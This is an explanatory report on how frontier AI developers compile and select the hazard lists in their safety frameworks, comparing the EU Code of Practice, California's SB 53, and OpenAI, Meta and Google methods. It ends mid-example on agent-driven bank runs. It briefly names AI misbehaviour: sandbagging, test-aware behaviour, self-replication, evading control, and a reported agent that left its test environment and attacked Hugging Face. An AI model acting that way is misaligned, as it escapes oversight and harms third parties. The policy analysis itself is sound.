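# How developers of frontier AI identify the hazards their safety frameworks track

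## What risk identification is and why a framework needs it

A frontier safety framework is a policy published by a developer, meaning a company that builds highly capable AI models. It sets out how the developer will find, measure and limit the severe harms its models could cause. Most frameworks work from a short list of hazards, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and risk identification is the work of producing that list. For each hazard, the developer typically describes a level of model ability that would be dangerous, tests new models against that level, and prepares safeguards for when a model reaches it.

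If a hazard is missing from the list, the developer sets no threshold for it, runs no test for it and has no safeguard ready. Good results on the other tests are no evidence about that hazard. Developers' lists differ. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them as they stood in December 2025. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, listed two hazards, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. Google DeepMind listed five, including harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind therefore had a threshold for models that are unusually good at manipulating people, but G42 did not.

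METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and the first companies began publishing theirs that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and the European Union has a Code of Practice with its own process for identifying risks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois among the states with frontier AI laws. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new duties, gives January 2026 as the start date for the California law, January 2027 for the New York law and 2028 for the first Illinois audits.

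A list of hazards can go out of date quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dates to December 2023 and, in the company's view, no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building.

### Hazard, risk, scenario, threat model

The basic vocabulary comes from general risk management. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) keeps a glossary for the field, ISO 31073, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) is an identical national edition. The glossary defines a *hazard* as a "source of potential harm". A bottle of drain cleaner in a kitchen cupboard is a hazard even if nobody is likely to drink it.

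A *risk scenario* is one concrete course of events in which the hazard leads to harm. For example, while a parent answers the door, a two-year-old opens the cupboard, unscrews the cap and swallows some of the liquid. A *threat model* describes more generally who or what could cause the harm, by which steps and by what means. In this example, small children can get at the liquid because the cupboard is low and has no latch, and the bottle's cap turns easily. *Risk* combines how probable the harm is with how severe it would be. A latch on the cupboard would lower the risk, but the hazard would remain.

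ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes gains as well as losses. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review of how standard risk management applies to the most capable AI systems, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the narrower definition that safety engineers use, the probability and severity of harm to people. This definition suits frameworks better because their purpose is to prevent severe harm.

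If a language model can find flaws in software, that ability is a hazard. A threat model might describe a criminal group that uses the language model to search widely used programs for weaknesses, writes malware that exploits one of them and plants it on company networks. A risk scenario would specify details such as the kind of group, the kind of target and the order of the steps. To get from the scenario to a risk, somebody has to estimate numbers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests surveying experts on which task a model would have to master before a cybercrime group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by ten percentage points.

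Ziosi and colleagues distinguish hazards proper, which are harmful by their nature (high voltage, pathogens), from other risk sources, such as poor data or unclear authority over decisions. This distinction is hard to apply to AI because a model that finds flaws in software is useful to the people who repair it as well as to those who attack it. It is simpler to use "hazard" for any source of potential harm, including the way a company configures a model or the tools it connects to the model.

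A *tracked category*, a term from OpenAI, is a class of hazard for which a framework sets thresholds, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three, which METR lists as biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A *capability threshold* is a described level of model ability within such a category. One of OpenAI's biology thresholds, for example, is the point at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

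### The order of the steps

ISO 31000, the general guideline that ISO (2018) publishes alongside the glossary, begins by setting the scope of the exercise and the criteria for how much risk the organisation may take. Four steps follow. *Identifying* risks means finding, recognising and describing them. *Analysing* them means understanding their nature and, where possible, their level. *Evaluating* them means comparing that level with the criteria, and *treating* them means choosing and carrying out a response. NSW Government's *Chapter 5*, a guide for public agencies in an Australian state, sums up identification as the question "What can happen and why?"

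In a framework, identification produces the categories and threat models. Model tests provide much of the analysis, comparing the results with the thresholds serves as the evaluation, and safeguards are the treatment. These steps match ISO's only loosely, because a test measures what a model can do, which is only one part of a risk. ISO also notes that the process is iterative in practice. For example, a tester who sees something odd in a nearly finished model may send colleagues back to the identification step.

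Each step in managing risk uses the results of the one before. A developer can't estimate the probability of an event it hasn't identified. ISO 31073 notes that residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment, "can contain unidentified risk". A developer may therefore be right about every hazard it examined and still underestimate the total risk that remains.

ISO asks organisations to consider, when identifying risks, the limits of their knowledge and the "biases, assumptions and beliefs of those involved". It also asks them to identify risks whether or not they control the source. For a developer, this widens the search considerably to include what criminals, customers and other companies might do with a model after release.

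### Finding, describing and choosing

People often use "risk identification" for three jobs that call for different skills. The first is finding candidates, which means collecting anything that might deserve attention into a long, rough list. The second is describing how each candidate could cause harm, using threat models and scenarios. The third is choosing which candidates the framework will track, which produces the short list that the public sees. ISO's definition of identification covers finding and describing. Choosing is closer to risk evaluation because it involves judging what matters enough to track.

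OpenAI has unusually explicit criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability must meet all five: it has to be plausible, measurable, severe and novel as a source of harm, and the harm has to be immediate or irreversible. A plausible and severe hazard can therefore still fail, for instance because nobody has worked out how to measure it. OpenAI keeps a second list for areas that may be severe but don't meet the criteria. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls these Research Categories and includes among them nuclear and radiological threats and sandbagging (a model's deliberate underperformance).

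Campos and colleagues reverse the burden of proof. They propose that a developer may leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and that the developer must document the reason. If two companies started with the same candidate risks and each applied a different one of these two rules, they could publish quite different lists.

An outsider who sees only the published list cannot tell whether a missing hazard was overlooked, which is a failure, or considered and rejected, which may not be. Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a risk register, which is a running record of the risks an organisation has identified. They want it to show the search's scope, assumptions and methods, and each change over time. Campos and colleagues, citing reviews from 2024, fault the early company policies for lacking systematic risk identification.

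This report covers how developers find and describe hazards. It also covers what information reaches the people who decide which hazards a framework tracks, and whether that information is good enough to base the decision on.

### Three ways a hazard can escape a framework

Sometimes a developer does not track a hazard that a paper or another company's framework has already described. Persuasion is an example. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it moved persuasion out, to be handled through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind was tracking harmful manipulation at the end of that year, and NVIDIA's framework also named persuasion and manipulation. OpenAI does cover the subject in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its regulatory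 duties. Comparing lists is enough to find this kind of gap, but whether the gap is a mistake depends on how well the other measures work.

A developer can identify a hazard but build a threat model that describes the wrong path to harm, or only one of several. Campos and colleagues give the example of long context, meaning a model's capacity to take in a great deal of text along with a request. A developer might assume that a model can help with biological weapons only through knowledge it absorbed in training. But with a long enough context, a user can give the model the relevant literature and the model can learn from it on the spot. A developer that removed dangerous papers from the training data, or tested the model only on what it already knew, would leave this route open.

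An **unnamed hazard** is one that nobody has described in a form that a reviewer could have put on a list. Nobody can give a current example, because doing so would name the hazard. Past cases can serve as examples in hindsight, provided that nobody had described them earlier in some overlooked report.

A hazard without precedent can still have a name. OpenAI reserves its highest threshold, Critical, for abilities that bring a real risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". In biology, this means a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. Such an event may never have happened, but OpenAI has named it and set a threshold for it. Ziosi and colleagues consider the systematic identification of events without precedent an open problem. Finding an unnamed hazard is even harder, because the searcher has no description to start from.

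The boundary between a new route and a new hazard also depends on how finely the list divides hazards. A model's ability to learn from long documents is a new route to a listed hazard if the entry reads "biological weapons", but it looks like a new hazard if the entry reads "dangerous knowledge acquired in training". Campos and colleagues use long context to illustrate the search for "unknown risks", although the resulting harm was familiar. When a developer reports that a procedure revealed a new risk, readers may want to check what the list said beforehand.

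### Missing a hazard and filling the list with noise

A risk identification procedure can fail by missing a hazard that matters, or by producing so many trivial, duplicated or far-fetched candidates that nobody can deal with them properly.

If a framework misses a hazard, it loses a chance to prevent the resulting harm. Tracking a hazard that doesn't warrant it mostly wastes time. For each category it tracks, OpenAI maintains a threat model, which an internal group reviews and approves, and then needs matching tests and safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that realistic tests are often slow and expensive, especially if they need many qualified participants. Testing for a hazard that doesn't warrant tracking takes those people away from one that does. A long list can also look more complete than it is, a warning about risk catalogues that Ziosi and colleagues repeat from earlier work.

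Rough arithmetic shows why missing a real hazard is a worse error than reviewing a false one. Suppose it costs *c* to review one more candidate, that the candidate has a probability *p* of being a real hazard the developer would otherwise miss, and that tracking it would avert a loss *L*. Review is worth the money when *pL* > *c*. If a review costs $20,000 and the loss would be $10 billion, the chance that the hazard is real need only exceed two in a million. That favours a wide search, but the argument is limited because almost anything a person can imagine would pass this test. In practice, a team has a fixed number of hours and must choose which candidates to review, using estimates of *p* that are guesses.

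Developers have good reason to keep finding hazards separate from choosing which ones to track. The search can be broad, since a bad candidate wastes little effort if somebody discards it early, and the selection can be strict. Campos and colleagues propose something similar for what testers find when they probe a model without a fixed list of harms. The findings go through several stages of triage, and only those that still look significant get a thorough review and a full risk model.

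The two errors also differ in how soon people notice them. Reviewers see hazards that don't belong on the list every week and complain about them, but a missed hazard may go unnoticed until it causes harm, and by then the people who drew up the list may have moved on. A team that adjusts its procedure in response to complaints will therefore probably cut too much. Keeping a record of discarded hazards and the reasons for dropping them gives some protection, because the team can reconsider a hazard when the reason no longer holds. For example, "no model can do this yet" may have been a sound reason to drop a hazard in 2023 and a poor one three years later.

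## What the EU Code of Practice and the main proposals ask for

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose AI models in the EU to assess and mitigate *systemic risks*. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of these models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models.

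On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out how a developer can meet this duty. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers the process from a first list of possible risks to a final report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

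Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists twenty-one signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, and adds that xAI signed only the safety chapter. Many signatories will never need that chapter because their models aren't advanced enough. The drafters expected it to apply to about five to fifteen companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text by the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

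### Compiling the list

Under Measure 2.1, a developer lists the potentially systemic risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code calls these "risks" even before anyone has estimated their size, when a safety engineer would call them hazards. The developer has to draw on examples in an appendix, which include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, the concentration of power, and risks to public mental health and non-human welfare.

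Samwald and colleagues also specify that the developer must consider relevant information, including general research and data and what it knows about its own model and similar ones, such as serious incidents and near misses. The developer must also consider relevant information from the AI Office (the part of the Commission that oversees these companies), the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, or other initiatives the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. If the AI Office learns of a new hazard, it can inform every signatory at once, and each must consider it.

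The developer then analyses the nature and sources of each candidate. Appendix 1.2 repeats the three elements of the legal definition as essential characteristics and adds six contributing ones, such as how fast the harm could unfold and how hard it would be to reverse. Appendix 1.3 lists thirty-seven possible sources of risk. Fourteen are capabilities, such as long-horizon planning, and ten are propensities, or behavioural tendencies, such as colluding with other models. The other thirteen concern what the model has access to and the setting in which people use it, such as its tools, number of users and level of human oversight. Ziosi and colleagues find that many company frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities and pay less systematic attention to access and setting.

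Suppose a developer wonders whether long conversations with its model could worsen users' mental health. This risk falls under public health and has one of the six contributing characteristics, because it grows with the number of users. Its sources might include the model's ability to persuade. The developer must also decide whether the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If an older, weaker chatbot would do the same damage, the developer could reasonably leave the risk off its systemic list, even if it harmed many people.

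Campos and colleagues' rule would require developers to justify excluding a known risk. It would probably keep this one, since a risk isn't negligible just because older models also pose it. The Code's scope is narrower because the Act addresses many other harms elsewhere or leaves them to other laws. A developer that uses only the Code's list may still miss important hazards.

The developer can't filter out four risks that the drafters specified in advance:

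- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons easier to design or acquire.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

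OpenAI signed the Code, so it has to assess harmful manipulation for the EU even though it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Every signatory has to assess at least the same four risks. But a developer may be tempted to assess only those four thoroughly and conclude in a short paragraph that nothing else on the list was systemic.

Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios for every risk that the developer identifies, but sets no minimum number or level of detail. The scenarios affect the later tests because testers trying to draw out a model's full abilities must at least match the skill of the people who would misuse it in the scenario. The tests can be much weaker if the scenario involves one inexperienced person than if it involves a well-funded criminal group. A scenario that underestimates the people who might misuse a model can therefore make the model look safer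 than it is.

### Gathering information

Measure 3.1 covers information that isn't tied to a specific model. Samwald and colleagues give eight methods as examples, and the developer chooses how widely and deeply to search:

- web searches
- literature reviews
- market analyses, for example of what other companies' models can do
- reviews of training data, for example for signs of tampering
- reviews of past incidents and incident databases
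- forecasts of general trends, such as growth in computing power
- interviews or panels with experts
- interviews, surveys and consultations with lay people, including vulnerable groups

The Code's measures come in a slightly awkward order. Measure 3.1, in the part on analysing risks, refers to information relevant to a particular systemic risk. But the developer also needs such information under Measure 2.1, before it has decided which risks to analyse. In practice, a team has to search broadly for candidate risks and then search again for details about the ones it keeps. A team that searches only for details about the four specified risks is unlikely to identify any others.

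The Code's recitals explain the principles behind it. Recital (g) applies the precautionary principle to risks that science can't yet fully assess. Under it, developers should extrapolate current adoption rates and research trends when they identify systemic risks. They should therefore consider what their models may soon be able to do and how many people may soon use them, as well as what they can observe today.

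Measure 3.5 requires developers to monitor a model after release. It suggests eleven methods, including user feedback, bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws), searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-preserving analysis of usage logs. The developer must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as no riskier than an approved earlier one. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

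The developer uses what it learns from monitoring in the next list under Measure 2.1. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office explained to signatories on 17 July 2026 how analysis of real-world use can support monitoring and contribute to risk assessment. This analysis helps with hazards that show up in ordinary use, but only after people have begun to use the model.

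### Where open-ended testing comes in

Measure 3.2 requires a developer's model evaluations to include open-ended testing, which has no fixed list of harms, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The requirement applies while the developer is analysing a risk it has already identified, and the stated purpose is to understand that risk better, so the measure does not require a search for new hazards.

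A team testing whether a model could help attack an electricity grid might ask it to run a simulated grid, with no attack involved, and find that its mistakes black out a region. Accidents of this kind don't fit neatly under any of the four specified risks. If the developer had not already put them on its own list, it would need some other way to add them in response to the finding.

Measure 1.2 requires a developer to return to the identification step if it judges the model's systemic risks unacceptable. That judgement covers the risks it has identified, which don't include the blackouts. The measure also requires continuous assessment, which the developer must widen if lighter tests at planned points, monitoring or serious incidents show the need. But it doesn't mention the open-ended tests of Measure 3.2 as a reason to do so.

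Measure 1.3 requires developers to review the whole framework every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to doubt that it is adequate. One such reason is that a model has developed materially different capabilities or propensities. The review could improve how the developer identifies hazards in future, but it doesn't directly make the developer reconsider the list of hazards for the model under test.

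Measure 7.6 comes closest to closing the gap. A developer must update its report on a model, and repeat the full process from identification onwards, if new developments suggest that its assessment was "materially inaccurate". A serious hazard missing from the list would surely qualify. For its most capable models, the developer must also provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. But these duties concern updates to an existing report. The first report is due only around the time the model goes on the market, and the blackouts came to light before then.

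Therefore, the open-ended testing that the Code *requires* helps identify new hazards mainly when the developer repeats the process. A developer can still run open-ended tests before it settles the list, because the Code's glossary allows model evaluation "in all stages" of risk assessment, including identification. Recital (g) favours looking ahead, but it is about extrapolating trends, so it doesn't create a duty to test early. Under another recital, the Code should be interpreted in line with its purpose, so a developer that ignored the blackouts because they turned up in the wrong test would have a weak defence.

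A developer could fix this by adding one rule to its framework that requires testers to report any possible hazard outside the list as a new candidate, and someone to decide before release what to do about it.

### What the developer has to write down

Under Measure 7.3, the developer's Model Report for the AI Office must describe how the developer identified risks of the five broad types, what it assumed about how people would use the model, and the results of its risk modelling. The developer must also describe the systemic risks it found and justify those findings. The report must include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

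The EU Code of Practice doesn't explicitly require the report to list the hazards that the developer considered and rejected, so a description of the process could leave them out. But under Measure 10.1, the developer must keep track of the "key decisions" in its risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. The AI Office can therefore ask whether the developer overlooked a hazard or considered and dropped it. The public usually can't, because developers need to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

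The identification step also affects how much work follows. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model with respect to a given risk if three conditions hold. The developer must foresee no materially different scenario for that risk, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The new model then needs no independent external evaluation for that risk. The benchmark condition limits abuse of this exemption, but a developer that foresees fewer new scenarios still has less work to do.

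### The procedure of Campos and colleagues

Campos and colleagues make open-ended testing part of risk identification. In their procedure, the developer first classifies known risks using published research and taxonomies such as the AI Risk Repository, a large collection of risks from earlier studies. It then looks for unknown risks through open-ended red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. Finally, it models how the risks from both steps could lead to harm.

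They want both the developer's staff and outside organisations to do the red-teaming. The testers need suitable expertise, enough time and resources, and adequate access to the model, and they must follow a systematic method for exploring it. The developer must promise not to interfere with or suppress what outsiders find. If the testers discover a new way for the model to cause harm, the developer revises its risk model. In the electricity grid example, the blackouts would go straight into the developer's triage of possible new risks, whatever the testers had set out to study.

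Campos and colleagues borrow their modelling methods from nuclear power and aviation. Engineers there use *event trees*, which start from something going wrong and follow what could happen next, and *fault trees*, which start from a failure and work back to its possible causes. An AI developer would break each path to harm into measurable steps, then concentrate on the scenarios that look most severe and most probable. It would also record its methods, the experts involved and the scenarios they produced. To choose which scenarios to concentrate on, the developer needs rough estimates of severity and probability before doing the detailed modelling that is supposed to supply them, so early guesses have a lot of influence.

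Timing is another difficulty. Campos and colleagues recommend doing as much of the risk modelling as possible before the final training run, so that it doesn't delay the release. But red-teaming requires a model to test, so the search for unknown hazards happens when a company is most eager to release the model and least wants a discovery that requires a new risk model. A developer could reduce the problem by red-teaming earlier versions during training, although these might not show everything the finished model can do.

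Koessler and Schuett, who reviewed risk assessment techniques for advanced AI developers in 2023, concentrate on methods that don't require a finished model. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Koessler and Schuett recommend taxonomies, to reduce blind spots, and fishbone diagrams, in which a team starts from a harmful event and draws possible causes as bones branching off a spine. They caution that the diagrams don't suit risks whose causes feed back on each other. For example, two companies might each cut their testing short because they expect the other to release first. Each one's haste then contributes to the other's, and a diagram with separate bones can't show this well. Campos and colleagues use the same diagrams later in the process, to sort through early findings from red-teaming.

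Ziosi and colleagues raise questions and deliberately propose no solutions. They say developers should also identify existing *controls*, the measures that reduce a risk, at this stage. They point out that many controls for advanced AI have no long record of use, so nobody knows how reliable they are. This matters because a developer may dismiss a hazard if it believes a safeguard already deals with it. They also note that companies often assess models early, but many harms appear only after other businesses build the models into their products.

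Some of the same people worked on these texts, which makes their broad agreement less convincing. Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code, and Henry Papadatos co-wrote both the *Open Problems* review and the procedure by Campos and colleagues. None of the texts includes a trial comparing how many hazards the recommended procedure and a simpler one find. The case for the recommended procedures rests on experience in other industries and on the plausibility of the steps.

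### What California fixes in advance

California's Senate Bill 53 settles much of the list through its definition of "catastrophic risk". The law covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

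- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

This definition excludes harm that builds up gradually across many small incidents. It has no separate entry for harmful manipulation, which every EU signatory has to assess. The item on cyberattacks covers only models that act without meaningful oversight, so it leaves out attacks in which a criminal closely directs a model to break into a bank's computers. The EU's version includes making attacks easier for such people.

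A developer can track more hazards than the law requires. But if it does only what California requires, it will count a newly discovered hazard only if the hazard could cause a large enough disaster in one of the ways the state's definition lists. The definition makes the duty clearer and easier to enforce, but gives companies less reason to look for hazards outside it. The EU's five broad types of risk leave more room for unexpected hazards, although a developer can still exclude many of these by arguing that they aren't specific to the most advanced models.

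### What enforcement has changed

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. A developer that skips risk identification may therefore face a penalty, whether or not it signed the Code. Models already on the market in August 2025 have a transition period, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

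The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that more than thirty companies had received requests (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). According to Mondaq, those companies were asked about copyright and training data, and a separate set of questions, sent to an unstated number of companies, covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Evaluations and monitoring both supply information for risk identification, which Mondaq doesn't list as a separate topic.

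If a company's answers are insufficient, the Commission can run its own evaluation of the model, which could reveal a hazard that the developer missed. A review of documents is less likely to do so, because a Model Report won't describe a hazard that nobody at the company thought of. An official who reads the report can still check whether the developer followed the steps and whether an obvious candidate is absent.

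In July an agent that ran on OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Under Measure 7.6, a serious incident or near miss that involves a similar model can be grounds for a new assessment, so other developers with comparable agents may have to revisit their own lists of hazards after such an attack. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman, asked about OpenAI's agents at a press briefing on 11 September, said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

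In October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies, and Arab 48 reports that it was drawing on recommendations from a scientific panel of sixty experts. Signatories have to consider relevant information from this panel and the AI Office, so either could help them find hazards they had overlooked, but someone has to look for those hazards first. In a July 2025 statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's drafters warned that at the AI Office "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They asked for a foresight unit with experts in the most advanced AI.

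The table below lists the main steps and the records a reviewer could ask to see. Some of the records are explicitly required, and others are what a team would normally produce if it had done the work.

| Step | Who requires or proposes it | Evidence it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| Compile candidate hazards | EU Code, Measure 2.1; Campos and colleagues | A dated long list with the source of each candidate |
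| Gather information from outside the model | EU Code, Measure 3.1 | Search records, incidents reviewed, forecasts and interview notes |
| Exclude candidates | EU Code, Measure 2.1 and Appendix 1.2; Campos and colleagues, with a stricter test | A written reason for each exclusion and the name of the person who decided |
| Include hazards fixed in advance | EU Code, Appendix 1.4; California's SB 53, through its definition | An assessment of each required hazard |
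| Write scenarios | EU Code, Measure 2.2; Campos and colleagues | Scenarios that specify the actor, the steps and the model's role |
| Test without a fixed list of harms | EU Code, Measure 3.2, while analysing identified risks; Campos and colleagues, in order to find unknown ones | Testers' instructions and access, logs, and findings outside the original list |
| Model the paths to harm | EU Code, Measure 3.3; Campos and colleagues | Diagrams or step-by-step paths, methods used and experts involved |
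| Identify existing controls | Ziosi and colleagues | A list of safeguards with evidence of how well each works |
| Monitor the model after release | EU Code, Measure 3.5 | Usage findings, outside reports and the developer's response to each |
| Repeat the process | EU Code, Measures 1.2 and 7.6 | An updated Model Report with a log of changes and reasons |
| Keep a risk register | Ziosi and colleagues | Scope, assumptions, methods and earlier versions of the list |

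## Starting from capabilities or starting from harms

A team listing candidate hazards can start from a model's capabilities or from a harm. In a *capability-first* search, the team asks what a model can do or will soon be able to do, and then what harm could follow. In a *threat-model-first* or *harm-first* search, it picks a harm, or someone who might want to cause one, and works back to the capabilities that would make the harm possible.

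Suppose a new model is good at planning chemical reactions. A capability-first team would notice this in the test results and ask who might misuse it. A harm-first team might start with a poison attack on a railway station, ask what usually stops people from carrying one out, and then check whether the model removes that obstacle. Both teams could identify the same hazard in this case, but they may reach different results when the hazard is less familiar.

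### Meta's exercise

Meta starts from harms. Meta (2025) described its method as "outcomes-led" in its first framework. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced that document on 7 April 2026, keeps the method, and Meta was still applying it in July, when it published the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) on one of its models. The exercise runs in this order:

1. Meta identifies catastrophic outcomes that it must prevent.
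2. For each outcome, it writes one or more threat scenarios that could be enough to cause it. Where people carry out the attack, Meta considers both states and other groups, and distinguishes skilled from unskilled attackers.
3. It works out the *enabling capabilities*, meaning what a model would have to be able to do for the scenario to succeed. Since 2026 it has also considered how models tend to behave.
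4. It designs tests to find out whether a model could "substantially contribute" to the scenario.

The 2026 framework has eight outcomes and twelve scenarios, in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Here are three of the scenarios in simplified form:

| Outcome to prevent | Threat scenario | Example of an enabling capability |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks that cause mass casualties or large financial losses become cheaper or easier | A model helps attackers break into a network with typical defences at much lower cost | Carrying out a whole intrusion without setting off alarms |
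| Less skilled people gain access to known biological or chemical weapons | A small group learns to carry out complex laboratory work | Explaining technical material to a non-expert |
| The developer can no longer judge a model's safety before release | A model's behaviour in tests doesn't predict its behaviour in use | Recognising a test and its purpose |

Meta repeats the exercise periodically. It holds workshops to look for new outcomes and scenarios, invites outside specialists "where relevant", and may consult them again when it designs new tests. Meta notes that for some risks it has to work with government officials, who have knowledge that nobody else has. It also draws on literature reviews, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses. But it sets no minimum number of experts or workshops, so a short meeting of its own staff could count.

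Meta then requires a proposed outcome to meet four criteria. It must be *plausible*, meaning that the team can trace a path to it and simulate at least one scenario along the way. It must be *catastrophic*. It must be *net new*, meaning that nobody could bring it about today at the same scale or cost without general-purpose AI. Its effects must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's five criteria are similar but apply to capabilities rather than outcomes.

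Meta's procedure still considers capabilities. For each advanced model, the company writes down what it expects the model to be able to do and compares it with similar models. If the model has new capabilities, Meta may run an extra exercise to see whether they pose new risks. Even when a capability prompts the exercise, participants look for outcomes and scenarios.

### Capability thresholds that come from harms

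A team can work back from a harm and still write the result down as a capability. So although METR lists capability thresholds among the common elements of the twelve frameworks it compared, this doesn't show that most developers start from capabilities. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes capability thresholds from outcome-based ones, which describe a threat scenario.

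Google DeepMind (2024) worked back from harms to capabilities. It began with four high-risk domains and identified the main paths through which a model could cause harm in each. It then defined each *critical capability level* as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. In biology, for example, it reasoned that non-experts lack the knowledge to develop many dangerous agents, so one of its thresholds was a model that significantly helps a non-expert develop a known biological threat.

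Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still derives the levels this way. Google considers a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the framework's thresholds, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the harmful scenarios. This reasoning works for the paths that the team analysed, since a model that lacks something essential can't complete them, but it doesn't cover a path that nobody thought of, which might require much less. Google now writes of the main *foreseeable* paths, a qualification missing from the 2024 definition.

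One of Google DeepMind's 2024 thresholds seems to start more from a capability than from a harm. A model meets it if the model could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind didn't tie this ability to a particular harm. It called the risks "difficult-to-predict" and pointed out that such a model could do harm in many ways.

OpenAI (2023) looked for a minimal set of "tripwires" by considering the catastrophic scenarios it could reasonably envision and asking which dangerous abilities would have to emerge first. It settled on four categories, which were cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. If the reasoning is right, testing for these four gives warning of many scenarios without a separate test for each. Autonomy is the clearest example, because OpenAI regarded it as a prerequisite for a model to copy itself out of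 the company, improve itself or acquire resources.

OpenAI also grouped the hazards partly for practical reasons. It wanted a fairly short list of categories so that specialists could build tests and safeguards for each one. It also expected that adapting a model to one domain would reveal more of what the model could do there. It acknowledged that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and that the categories were likely to interact.

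*OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, approves of the framework's structure but argues that its thresholds are far too high. It says a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching the top level, Critical, in any category. OpenAI's rules partly address this, because they barred the release of any model that still scored High in even one category after safeguards. But the post considers the High thresholds too high as well. OpenAI also scored each ability separately, which might miss the danger of a model that combines moderate skill at hacking with moderate skill at persuasion.

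### A bank run in both directions

A bank run falls outside the four risks the EU Code specifies. It happens when so many customers withdraw their money at once that the bank, which has lent most of it out, can't pay them all.

Suppose a bank holds $100 billion in deposits and can raise $20 billion in cash within a day. Customers with a quarter of the deposits have given control of their accounts to *AI agents*, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as transferring money, and have told them to keep the savings safe. A false report about the bank's losses appears online. The agents read it and, within minutes, try to move $25 billion to other banks. The bank is $5 billion short, even though every agent followed its instructions.

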